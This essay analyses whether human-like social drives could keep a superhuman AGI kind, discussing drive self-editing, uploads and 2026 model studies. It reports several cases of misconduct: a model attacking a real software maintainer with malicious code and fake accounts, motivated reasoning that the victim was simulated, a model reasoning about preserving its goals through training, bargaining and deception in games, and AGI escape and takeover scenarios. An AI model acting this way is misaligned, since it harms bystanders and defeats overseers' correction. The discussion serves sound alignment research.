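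An agent might avoid getting hooked on editing its own drives by never trying it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this kind of choice "deliberate incomplete exploration". It works because the agent's desires can't adjust to a reward it has never had. But a single experiment could be enough to make the agent want another.

### Giving up a drive in small steps

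In the writer Scott Alexander's 2012 version of the Gandhi story, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He might accept, because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. But he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when deciding whether to take a second pill.

Guilt could disappear in the same way, because an agent's objection to losing its guilt would come partly from the guilt itself. Suppose each edit removes a tenth of the agent's remaining guilt and brings other benefits worth 3 points. At full strength, the agent's guilt makes an edit feel bad by 5 points, so it refuses the first one. This objection shrinks in proportion to the guilt that is left. If a fault or an ordinary change of heart halved the agent's guilt, the objection would fall to 2.5 points. The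 agent would then accept the edit, and each later edit would be easier to accept than the last.

An agent with enough foresight could see where its edits would lead and refuse to start. It could also set a limit in advance and find a way to bind itself to that limit, which was roughly Alexander's advice to Gandhi. Both approaches require the agent to predict what its edits will do. *Preference stability* notes that less advanced agents might not know which changes to their own code would preserve their preferences. An AGI might be able to edit itself some time before it could do so safely.

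### Learning too much or too little

An agent's desires can also go wrong without any deliberate editing, because ordinary learning keeps changing them. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this sculpting. Each reward or punishment shapes the agent's desires, so over time they fit its reward function more closely.

Over-sculpting happens when an AGI's desires fit its reward function too closely, including the function's mistakes. Suppose that programmers reward an AGI whenever people give it positive feedback. With enough experience and intelligence, it may discover that kidnapping people's families gets excellent feedback. Programmers could try to prevent this by stopping the updates to its desires before it learns to exploit the mistake. Byrnes doubts that stopping all updates at a fixed time would work, partly because the AGI may learn a bad desire before the intended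 one. For example, people get annoyed as soon as they catch an AGI misleading them, so "don't get caught being misleading" may be easier to learn than "don't be misleading", and stopping early would then preserve the wrong lesson.

Under-sculpting happens when updates to an agent's desires stop too soon, and the agent can cause this itself. Byrnes imagines a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament who is offered a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed. An AGI in his position could go further and switch off the part of its code that updates its desires. It could also inspect each update before it took effect and reject any it disliked. Either step would be good if its desires were already good, but otherwise it would prevent anyone from correcting them.

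Which desires it locked in might depend on the order in which it learned them, or on the random numbers used to start its training. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with how the AGI would apply its old desires to new situations. For example, if it had a fixed desire to be helpful, should it talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith? What we mean by "helpful" gives reasons both for and against. As with "human flourishing", an AGI without social instincts to consult might settle the question almost at random.

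Byrnes first thought that paused learning was an important part of what makes people kind. He imagined an all-powerful being called Omega offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he agreed to the destruction of a distant planet full of happy aliens, which nobody would ever know about. He would refuse, but an AI whose reward depended only on its visible behaviour might learn from experience that it benefits from secret wrongdoing. Byrnes suggested that the human brain learns what a person is from people who are physically present and doesn't unlearn it when they are absent, so we go on caring about people we can't see.

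In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he partly corrects this. He still thinks the description is accurate, but says that paused learning by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. He would refuse Omega's offer mainly because his reward function responds to his *belief* that the aliens are suffering, wherever they are. So an AGI that wanted to stay kind couldn't just freeze its desires. It would also have to keep a drive that responds to how it thinks others are doing.

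### Two dilemmas

Byrnes's 2026 *Notes* frames the problem of sculpting as two related dilemmas. The visceral reaction updating dilemma, which his pessimist raised earlier, is about gut reactions, such as the feeling that a plan is dishonest. The value drift dilemma is about values that people might want to make permanent, such as the belief that torture is bad.

| | If it keeps changing | If it stops changing |
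|---|---|---|
| Gut reactions | The agent learns to exploit errors in whatever trains them | They lose their meaning as the agent's understanding changes |
| Values | Nobody can predict what the agent will eventually want | The agent can't grow morally, and its values may fail in new conditions |

The first dilemma arises if, for example, an AGI learns what counts as dishonest from the reactions of people it talks to. If it keeps learning from them, it may eventually invent a form of persuasion so pleasant that nobody objects, and conclude that this is honest. If it stops learning before then, its sense of dishonesty will cover only the kinds of conversation it has already had. It might not feel that it was wrong to use a new technology to alter people's memories directly, because it had never associated anything like that with lying.

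The second dilemma is similar. An AGI free to revise its views on torture might someday decide that torture is fine. If its designers instead permanently defined torture as causing severe pain to a human body, it might remain opposed to that but see nothing wrong with tormenting a digital mind.

Byrnes describes rejecting one plan because the AI would keep learning, then also rejecting an alternative in which it would stop. He eventually began to suspect that alignment had no good solution. He now thinks he should have been more willing to accept one side of each dilemma.

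He tentatively favors mostly letting both reactions and values keep changing, since humanity already lives this way and an AGI could use its foresight to protect what mattered most to it. Delaying the AGI's contact with radically new technology might postpone some of the trouble, but he warns that philosophical thinking alone could transform how it understands the world.

Both reasons are weaker for an agent that can edit its drives. Human values have changed a lot over the centuries, but babies are still born with roughly the same drives as their ancestors. A society can teach its children to despise outsiders, but some of those children will still feel sorry for the first outsider they see in pain. An AGI that had removed its sympathy would have nothing comparable to correct its values. Continuing to learn from innate reactions is much safer if the agent can't choose them.

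The appeal to foresight also fits badly with Byrnes's own account of why people accept changes in their values. An agent with foresight can see how its values are likely to change, but it will step in only if it objects to the change. If its wishes about its own desires come mostly from the people it admires, it will object only if they would. Designers could try to make it admire people who value constancy about a few things, such as never deceiving people, and are open-minded about the rest, but they would also have to hope that it kept admiring those people.

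Byrnes addresses self-editing directly in one footnote to the *Notes*. He thinks all his proposals would be reflectively stable if they worked at all, meaning that the AGI would examine its motivations and choose to keep them, even though it could change them, but he adds, "I didn't think about it too carefully." That stability is hard to reconcile with his prediction in *6 reasons* that reflection could change an AGI with Approval Reward even more than it changes people. Both could be true if the AGI's desires changed while its underlying drives stayed the same. But people's drives stay the same largely because people can't rewrite them, and Byrnes hasn't explained why an AGI that could rewrite its own drives would keep them.

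## Do today's AI models or human uploads offer better evidence?

Kings and business students differ from a superhuman agent in many ways. An upload, a running copy of a particular human brain on a computer, would be a closer comparison because it would combine real human social instincts with a program's speed and ease of copying, but nobody has made one. Another closer comparison is a large language model, which learns mainly by predicting human writing. Many of these models already act as if they want approval and respect social norms, although nobody gave them a circuit like the one Byrnes proposes.

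### A kind person on a fast computer

To make an upload, researchers would have to scan a brain in enough detail to simulate how its cells affect each other. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also leaves out a lot, such as how each connection changes as the brain learns.

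The main argument for trusting an upload is that its makers could copy compassion without understanding it, which engineers building a social-instinct AGI can't do. Suppose researchers upload Ruth, a doctor who has run a hospital honestly for 40 years. A faithful copy would include circuits that no neuroscientist has discovered and her memories of growing up among other people. The researchers would also know far more about her character than about any new machine's. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed inherited human motives among the possible advantages of uploads over other kinds of AI.

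Byrnes's easy argument for trusting an AGI requires it to be within the human range in every respect. Ruth's copy nearly meets this requirement when it first wakes up. But if it runs 1,000 times faster than a brain, within about a month it will have lived longer than any person on record.

The copy could also duplicate itself, so its closest colleagues might be thousands of other Ruths with the same blind spots. The economist Robin Hanson predicted in *The Age of Em* (2016) that competition would fill a world of uploads with copies of the most productive people, probably fewer than a thousand originals. In such a world, kindness would help someone get copied only if it was commercially useful.

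If Byrnes is right about sociopathy, a small scanning error that lowered the copy's arousal towards other people might be enough to remove most of its compassion. Testers would soon notice if the copy couldn't speak, but they might miss this error. The copy would still remember how Ruth treated her patients and could imitate that, perhaps without realising that anything was missing.

Unlike people, uploads can be restarted from a saved state that others already trust, a safeguard Carl Shulman discussed in a 2010 paper. If researchers trusted Ruth's copy for one month of its own experience, and it ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have to restart it about every 44 minutes. This would limit how far its values could drift, but it would also prevent the copy from becoming wiser, and notes left by earlier copies could still pass on some of the drift. Shulman also warned that groups of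 copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared purpose could become powerful enough to override human values.

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers a scenario in which plans to use whole brain emulation (uploading) have already failed. His reasoning still implies that uploads would solve part of the problem, because nobody would have to write code for Sympathy Reward or teach Ruth's copy what a person is. But the copy would face both of his dilemmas about whether reactions and values should keep changing, and it might still stop caring about human approval once it no longer needed people.

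If Ruth's copy could edit itself, it could also test a change on a duplicate before adopting it. This would make accidents less likely but editing more tempting. An upload therefore seems safer than an AGI with a rough imitation of human drives, if somebody can make an accurate upload first. Bostrom worried that research on uploading could teach engineers enough about the brain to build an AI inspired by it long before they could copy a whole person.

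### Manners without a social circuit

A person may apologise because she feels guilty. A language model learns to apologise from what people write, and its developers then reward answers they like. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes accepts that this training produces some of the behaviour we would expect from Approval Reward, but he attributes that behaviour largely to imitation of humans, most of whom have the drive itself.

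Some people find this reassuring because it suggests that developers can get decent behaviour without solving the neuroscience of compassion. Pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Asked who is right, Byrnes writes, "Beats me." He doesn't expect language models to become AGI, so he wouldn't learn much from either answer about the systems he worries about. That is a sensible reason for him to research other questions, but if they do become AGI, this dispute could be the most important one to settle.

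Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a well-known case for pessimism in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current training methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. A superintelligent AI with such drives could take over the world and turn it into whatever it most wanted, which would almost certainly be worthless to humans.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, doubts that the drives have to be so strange. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns what "honesty" means from human writing, so later training may be able to attach a motive to that concept. Carlsmith grants that understanding honesty isn't the same as caring about it. But he points out that models often behave well in situations unlike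 their training, and thinks anyone who counts their bad behaviour as evidence should count this too.

He also notes that when models have misbehaved, it has mostly been for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, and that they haven't yet gone rogue to pursue a bizarre long-term goal. Still, he finds some of their written reasoning creepy and thinks their motives may turn out to be quite alien.

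Carlsmith's main argument is that alien motives could still be safe. Image classifiers can make mistakes no human would, yet they are often reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI might refuse to seize power for reasons no person would think of. He wants an AI to judge each action directly by whether it follows its instructions. Such an agent might refuse to lie now even if refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. This is close to what Byrnes calls a virtue-based desire, although the virtue here is mainly obedience.

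Carlsmith's argument is strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He contrasts these with a "sovereign" AI that would not accept correction and that people would trust to shape the future. He agrees that slightly wrong long-term goals could be disastrous in a sovereign, and a superhuman agent free to ignore people would be much closer to one. He also says that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if they had strange drives, and that strange motives would make their behaviour harder to predict.

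### What if the resemblance is deep?

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that a deep resemblance to humans is part of the problem, though both sides tend to assume it would be good. Human writing describes friendship and mutual aid, but also colonial treaties, debt traps and ultimatums. They think a model learns this whole range of behavior, including that people with a lot of leverage often use it.

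On this view, a model is usually helpful because most everyday human dealings are cooperative, and training with human feedback strengthens its tendency to cooperate without removing its other tendencies. If the model has power over someone and a strong reason to use it, coercion may become the most natural continuation. Sornette and colleagues treat blackmail as an extreme form of bargaining, in which one side dictates the terms for keeping a secret.

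They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and it leaves much unexplained. Human writing also contains many condemnations of blackmail. Models from the same company presumably learn from much of the same writing, yet they can behave very differently, so later training must matter a lot. But the argument suggests that a perfect imitation of humanity would include how people behave when nobody can stop them.

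### A model that gave the right answer and did the wrong thing

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models. The testers deliberately gave it internet access and turned off its usual cyber safeguards. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how it instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

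Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. During long tasks, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited this summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

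Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. But after about four edits, when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. The attacks mostly stopped only when the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

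The ban therefore had much more effect than the information that someone would get hurt. This looks more like imperfect rule-following than compassion, and it somewhat supports Carlsmith's emphasis on instructions. Ethics professors show a similar but much smaller gap between what they say about meat and what they eat.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument like this, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had too strongly rewarded finishing tasks, though their evidence for this is indirect.

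A person can avoid the pain of sympathy by ceasing to see a victim as human. Mythos 5 seems to have reached a similarly convenient belief, that the maintainer was simulated, without any known sympathy to avoid. In Byrnes's model, a social-instinct AGI that believed the maintainer was real would find the thought of hurting them unpleasant, so it might stop where Mythos 5 continued. But that unpleasantness would also give it a reason to decide that the maintainer was simulated, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

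Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model attempted to deliver malicious code and the main reason given when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
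| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but only Opus 5.5 held back mostly because the attack was wrong or outside its task. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles it faced. This is a small example of how greater power can reveal an existing disposition.

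Even Opus 5.5's record is hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models were more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and models that suspected this generally didn't attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may have better motives, or they may just be better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

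### Behaving well for the sake of a future self

A model may also try to influence its own later values. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasons about how its present actions could affect later training. For instance, it may consider that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future, or ask what kind of agent it wants to be. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training.

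A person with Approval Reward might ask the same question about what kind of person to be, but an agent protecting any goal could ask it too. Højmark and Newman guess that GLM-5.3 picked up the habit from trying to earn high scores during training. If so, the habit would be less like conscience and more like a student's attempt to work out what the examiner wants.

So far, GLM-5.3 seems to be protecting goals that it thinks its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them by behaving well in training. A social-instinct AGI could do this too if it understood its own training. Its makers might see years of kind behaviour and be unable to tell whether the kindness came from its social drives or from an effort to avoid correction.

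### Giving models power over each other

Two experiments from 2026 gave language models power over other agents. They resemble the laboratory studies of human power, with tokens or imaginary dollars as the stakes.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) put five AI agents in a group and gave each 20 tokens per round. Whatever they contributed to a common pool grew by 60 percent and was split equally among them. Each contributed token returned only 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent would give nothing. But if every agent gave everything, each would end the round with 32 tokens. In some versions, one agent became a manager who could reward or punish the others, and the agents held an election every five rounds.

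Without a salary for managers, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals. When managers earned five tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o did, often offering favours for votes. Most models broke more promises when punishment was made anonymous, although GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0 to 2.4 percent. Good behaviour in one role didn't reliably predict good behaviour in another. Grok contributed in only 16 percent of cases when it had no manager, yet groups that it managed did nearly as well as Claude's, which were among the best.

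Seyedin and colleagues compare these patterns with corruption and entrenched leadership in human institutions. Some of the comparisons are weak. Groups of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, but copies that think alike may have had no reason to prefer another candidate. Claude made many private deals and still managed its groups well, so the number of deals is a poor measure of whether a manager cares about others.

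In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested a larger difference in power. Four copies of a model shared a pool worth $120. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to $120, but if less than $12 was left, the pool was gone for good. In one version, all four were equals. In another, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took, but had the same $30 limit as they did. In a third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

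The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Borah ran each version only five times per model.

| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

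Power clearly made things worse for most models. The difference was most striking for GPT-5, whose groups always survived with a boss and never with a king, even though its leaders took an average of about 37 percent of what the others had left in both versions. The king may have ruined the pool by taking a very large amount once, or the other three may have taken more when playing alongside a king.

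It is tempting to conclude that the failed kings were selfish, but a selfish king who planned ahead would have preserved the pool. Each round, a player earned a third of what they took plus a quarter of whatever everyone left behind. Suppose that the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns

*75/3 = 25*

and then nothing for the rest of the game. A king who takes only $15 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. That king earns

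*15/3 + 60/4 = 20*

in every round, or 240 over 12 rounds. So the failures show bad planning at least as much as a lack of care.

The last round separates the two better, because the king has no later rounds to protect. With $75 left, a king who takes everything earns $25, and one who takes nothing earns $75/4 = $18.75. Taking everything gains the king $6.25 and costs the other three a total of $56.25. In the example runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the two most successful kings, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, as a patient but selfish ruler would.

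That doesn't prove that these models care about nobody. Borah's agents had the goal of maximising their payoff, so a king who took everything in the last round may just have been pursuing that goal. The other players were also copies of the same model, and it isn't obvious that anyone should feel sorry for them. Most of the models in both experiments were well behind the best available in 2026. The results may still be a useful warning that a model's behaviour among equals is weak evidence of how it will behave in charge.

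### What a real drive would add

None of these systems has a drive that rewards it for believing that somebody is happy, so neither their failures nor their successes show whether such a drive would work. Language models also do much of their learning before release, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning from its drives for as long as it ran. That learning might repair its values or slowly corrupt them, and a test that lasts 12 rounds, or even several days, would probably miss either change.

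The models also had power only inside the games, and the experimenters could stop them at any time. Even Mythos 5, which reached real people, ran on computers that AISI could switch off. An agent that knew nobody could switch it off might behave much worse, or it might behave better because it had less to fear.

Language models make a social-instinct AGI harder to test, because they show that an AI can act guilty, loyal or eager for approval just by learning from people who are. If engineers added Sympathy Reward to an AI that had read millions of human books, it might behave kindly even if the reward did nothing. To find out, they could train a second copy in the same way but without Sympathy Reward, and give both copies a chance to gain something by hurting someone. If the two behaved alike, the engineers would have no evidence that Sympathy Reward had any effect.

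## Can the drives be redesigned so that care survives power?

Engineers wouldn't have to copy human social instincts exactly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests several changes that might make those instincts safer in a powerful agent. He hopes to find plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed" for a situation in which one team has already built a ruthless brain-like AGI, other teams are probably no more than a year or two behind, and attempts to pause AI development have failed.

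### Removing spite

In Byrnes's model, people enjoy an enemy's suffering because their friend-or-enemy value for that person is negative. The obvious fix is to keep the value positive for everyone. If it couldn't fall below +0.1, the enemy's suffering in the earlier example would give the onlooker a reward of −0.06 instead of +0.45. Byrnes thinks an AGI without spite could still work out that somebody had to stop a bully, because it could care about the victims.

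He is more worried that, as a side effect, an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it. He believes people read others' feelings partly through their own, and an AGI that did the same might see a man's delight at ruining a rival as ordinary happiness and be pleased for him.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a very simple version of this kind of mind-reading. One simulated agent has food, and its partner can't reach any. At each step the first agent either eats or passes food to the partner. When it could see that the partner was hungry but had no stake in this, it didn't learn to help. It did learn to help when the partner's hunger also counted as its own discomfort:

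*total discomfort = own discomfort + w × partner's discomfort*

Yoshida and Man set *w* to 0.5. A well-fed agent that passes food runs a 10 percent risk of becoming hungry itself, but it certainly relieves a hungry partner. For an agent that looks one step ahead, sharing is therefore the better choice whenever *w* is greater than 0.1. In a related result, Balogh proved that if a learner's goals and inputs don't depend on what happens to the recipient, swapping the labels on harmful and harmless outcomes doesn't change how the learner develops. Both results support Byrnes's view that designers have to add care deliberately.

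In a later experiment, the agent could see only an outward "expression" of its partner's energy level. It learned to interpret its own expressions and then applied the same method to its partner's. In a corridor with five positions, the pair survived for about 2,800 steps on average when the agent had learned to do this, and about 1,200 when it hadn't. But both agents expressed hunger, their only feeling, in exactly the same way, and an AGI and a human would have much less in common.

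Byrnes suggests keeping a trace of spite, perhaps only during training. Alternatively, the AGI could learn about human emotions from videos, and engineers could then find and label its concepts of those emotions. He leans towards labelling, but nobody has a model of human emotions complete enough to guide it. Labelling would also raise the earlier dilemma about whether to keep updating the agent's reactions.

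A commenter on the *Notes* doubted that engineers could separate friendship from enmity, because the same processes probably produce both. The commenter also expected a more capable system to resist the separation, but offered no experiment to support either claim. In Byrnes's circuit the change is easy because it only limits one number. However, an AGI that took no pleasure in anyone's suffering could still learn to treat people as rivals if they kept getting in its way.

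### Choosing whom it cares about

Engineers could replace the brain's crude person detectors with ordinary software for recognising faces and speech. This might prevent some of the moral-circle errors discussed earlier, such as caring about teddy bears. Byrnes would also reward the AGI for paying attention to people, which could make it less likely to look away from suffering.

Byrnes's gut feeling is that the detectors should respond to people and not to animals. Animals would then do as well as people wanted them to, and he thinks people mostly want them to do well when this requires no sacrifice. But it often does require one, as factory farming shows. A narrow detector could also miss people who had changed a great deal. Byrnes wants humans to be free to become uploads or something stranger, and an upload may have no face to detect.

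A more general detector might look for anything that acts like an agent. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes a system that would find agents without being told where they are and work out how they make decisions. The drawback for this purpose is that a detector of all agents would respond to both a chess program and a child. The paper's own test subjects are AIs trained to play games.

The commenter who doubted that engineers could separate friendship from enmity pointed out that a moral circle can fade gradually rather than end sharply. Suppose an agent's concern for someone falls with the square of their distance from it, whether geographical or ideological. A person three times as far away would get a ninth as much. If concern fell with the fourth power, they would get one eighty-first. An AGI could recognise everyone as a person and still care almost entirely about one country.

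### Choosing whose approval it wants

The same kind of software could determine whose approval the AGI finds rewarding. An AGI could get Sympathy Reward from watching videos, but it would get Approval Reward only when someone reacts to it. Byrnes imagines chosen people talking with it, giving it problems and saying "great!" when it solves them.

Praise from real people could teach the AGI to flatter them. Byrnes would still have it want some of their approval, because he wants it to share what it learns with them and thinks wanting their approval encourages respect for things like democratic fairness.

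Choosing the people doesn't determine what the AGI will do to please them. Suppose engineers choose Hugh, who values honesty and approves of every statement that seems honest to him. Out of 100 statements, 90 are true and seem true, 5 are false but seem true, and 5 are true but seem false. The rule "seem honest to Hugh" correctly predicts whether he approves of all 100 statements, while the rule "be honest" does so for only 90.

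Stopping the AGI's learning early probably wouldn't help. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest first, because how it comes across affects Hugh's reaction immediately. It might end up with an ordinary desire for status and lie to Hugh whenever that worked.

### Starting from a dislike of confusion

This is why Byrnes is wary of the "person-first" route to pride, in which an agent adopts whatever the people it admires care about. In the earlier wine example, if Bob learned about wine mainly to impress his friends, he might stop at a few clever phrases. On the "desire-first" route, he loves wine to begin with, so he would probably want to know what he was drinking even when alone.

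Byrnes would start by giving an AGI an innate dislike of confusion and an innate pleasure in understanding things. These drives alone wouldn't make it safe, since any agent with a goal, including one planning a robbery, has reason to avoid confusion. He hopes they would grow into pride in being clear and truthful with others, as he believes they did in him.

He thinks pride in compassion can develop similarly. People learn that it is good to be around those who are kind to them, come to admire kindness, and then take pride in being kind themselves. A superhuman agent might not learn this, because it would gain little from anyone's kindness.

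The weak point is the step from wanting to understand things to wanting others to understand them. A spy, for example, may hate being confused but still try to confuse other people. Byrnes once explained this step by saying that people assume others share their tastes. But that assumption is often false, and an intelligent AGI would presumably correct it. He now leans towards an explanation based on the "cross-talk" between thoughts mentioned earlier, which could survive in an agent with no false beliefs, though he is unsure how it works. He also doesn't know whether the AGI would need human-like emotions of its own. If it did, labelling its concepts of human emotions wouldn't be enough.

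Byrnes admits that nobody who knew only about algorithms would invent such a "crazy and convoluted" plan. His imaginary pessimist asks how it could stay stable through huge differences in power, new technologies and self-modification. His optimist replies that the plan may look convoluted only because nobody has found the general theory behind it, and that finding it might lead to better designs unlike anything in humans. This possibility is a good reason to look for the theory, but it doesn't make the present plan more reliable.

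*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a more direct way to reduce lying, which is to train a language model so that its internal activity is more similar when it processes text about itself and text about others. The researchers trained each of three models this way five times and tested every trained version on 250 examples. The models deceived others much less often than before. However, the examples were variations on a short written scenario, and a model can represent itself and others similarly without caring about either.

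### An adviser that talks before anyone acts

Byrnes's favourite plan uses this honesty in a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". The AGI could read every book and website but not change them. It would think perhaps 100 times faster than he does, try to work out how humanity could protect itself from a dangerous superintelligence, and then discuss the options with people.

He prefers this to an AGI that just wants to be helpful, because most people don't consider it helpful to keep arguing with someone who is wrong. A helpful AGI might therefore tell its users what they want to hear. He also prefers it to an AGI that would solve the problem by itself. An adviser wouldn't need such an exact idea of a good future, because people would decide what to do with its advice.

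The plan also postpones some distribution shifts. The adviser could think about the effects of a new technology before anyone built it, and help its makers prepare. But at 100 times human speed it could do a century of philosophy in a year, which might change how it understood the world. It might also need to do dangerous research to understand a danger, although it could explain why and let people decide whether it should.

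People might ignore good advice, especially if it called for something drastic. The adviser could earn their trust by making accurate forecasts or proving theorems. It might also be extremely persuasive, but then it could persuade them of false things too, and its makers would have given it a great deal of power even though it could only talk.

The adviser would also need to care about the future enough to work on the right problems, but not so much that it escaped and took over. Some people seem to manage this, including Byrnes, who says he wouldn't want to be a benevolent dictator because the responsibility would terrify him. Nobody knows how to give an AGI that reluctance, and an adviser that escaped would be the unchecked superhuman agent the plan was meant to avoid. Byrnes says of his favourite plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but every other plan he can think of seems worse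 to him.

### Would competition favour selfish versions?

Even a successful design might not last if less caring AGIs earned more money or spread faster. Byrnes expects competition to replace generous social-instinct AGIs with selfish ones.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when people would do well alongside powerful AI. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people would need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before AI. An AI that cared nothing for them might still give them that much if it needed their work. But if it could produce 95 percent as much without them, it would lose more by giving up a tenth of the resources than by doing without their help. People would then do well only if they could seriously harm the AI's interests or if the AI cared about them.

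In the same model, if AIs that keep more resources for themselves also spread faster, caring AIs last only while someone reliably penalises the others. For example, developers might retire uncaring AIs, or customers might stop using them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly concludes that mutual benefit isn't enough for AIs that help people to last, because they must also gain some advantage over AIs that don't. Both conclusions come from mathematical models and depend on their assumptions about how AIs spread.

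Selection can also remove a good trait by accident. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents used the same language model but had different written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. In one market, the agents paid for every word or part of a word they produced but paid no penalty for wrong answers. Over 25 rounds, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy didn't fall.

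Compassion could disappear from AGIs in the same way. If attending to people made an AGI slower, a market that rewarded speed might favour AGIs that did less of it, even if no customer wanted a callous AGI.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

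Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, suggest that good behaviour lasts longer if the agent has learned it from more experience. In their model, an agent follows or breaks a rule roughly in proportion to how often each choice has been rewarded. Suppose an agent has been rewarded 99 times for following a rule and once for breaking it, so it breaks the rule 1 percent of the time. It then enters a training environment that rewards only finishing the task, which always requires breaking the rule.

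| Past rewards for following / breaking the rule | Breaks the rule at first | After 10 rounds | Rounds until it breaks the rule half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 / 1 | 1% | 10% | 98 |
| 990 / 10 | 1% | 2% | 980 |

More experience makes the agent much harder to corrupt, but some extra violations begin almost immediately. This protection also weakens if the agent forgets old experience. A fixed prohibition would avoid both problems, but Brennan and colleagues warn that later experience could not be used to correct a mistaken one.

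A social-instinct AGI would have an advantage over this simple learner because its reward function would keep rewarding kindness during later training. It wouldn't depend only on memories of being rewarded. But a company could still turn Sympathy Reward down if kindness made its product less profitable.

### Could several agents keep each other in check?

Byrnes mostly plans for one dominant AI. If there were several AGIs of similar power instead, they might join forces against any member that tried to take over, as Boehm's foragers did. An agent with Approval Reward would also have peers whose disapproval it took seriously.

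Whether this made people safer would depend on how many good agents it took to stop a bad one and whether the agents were likely to go bad together. Suppose each AGI has a 5 percent chance of wanting to seize power.

| Situation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One dominant AGI | 5% |
| Ten independent AGIs, any one of which could succeed alone | 40% |
| Ten independent AGIs, at least six of which must join in | 0.0003% |
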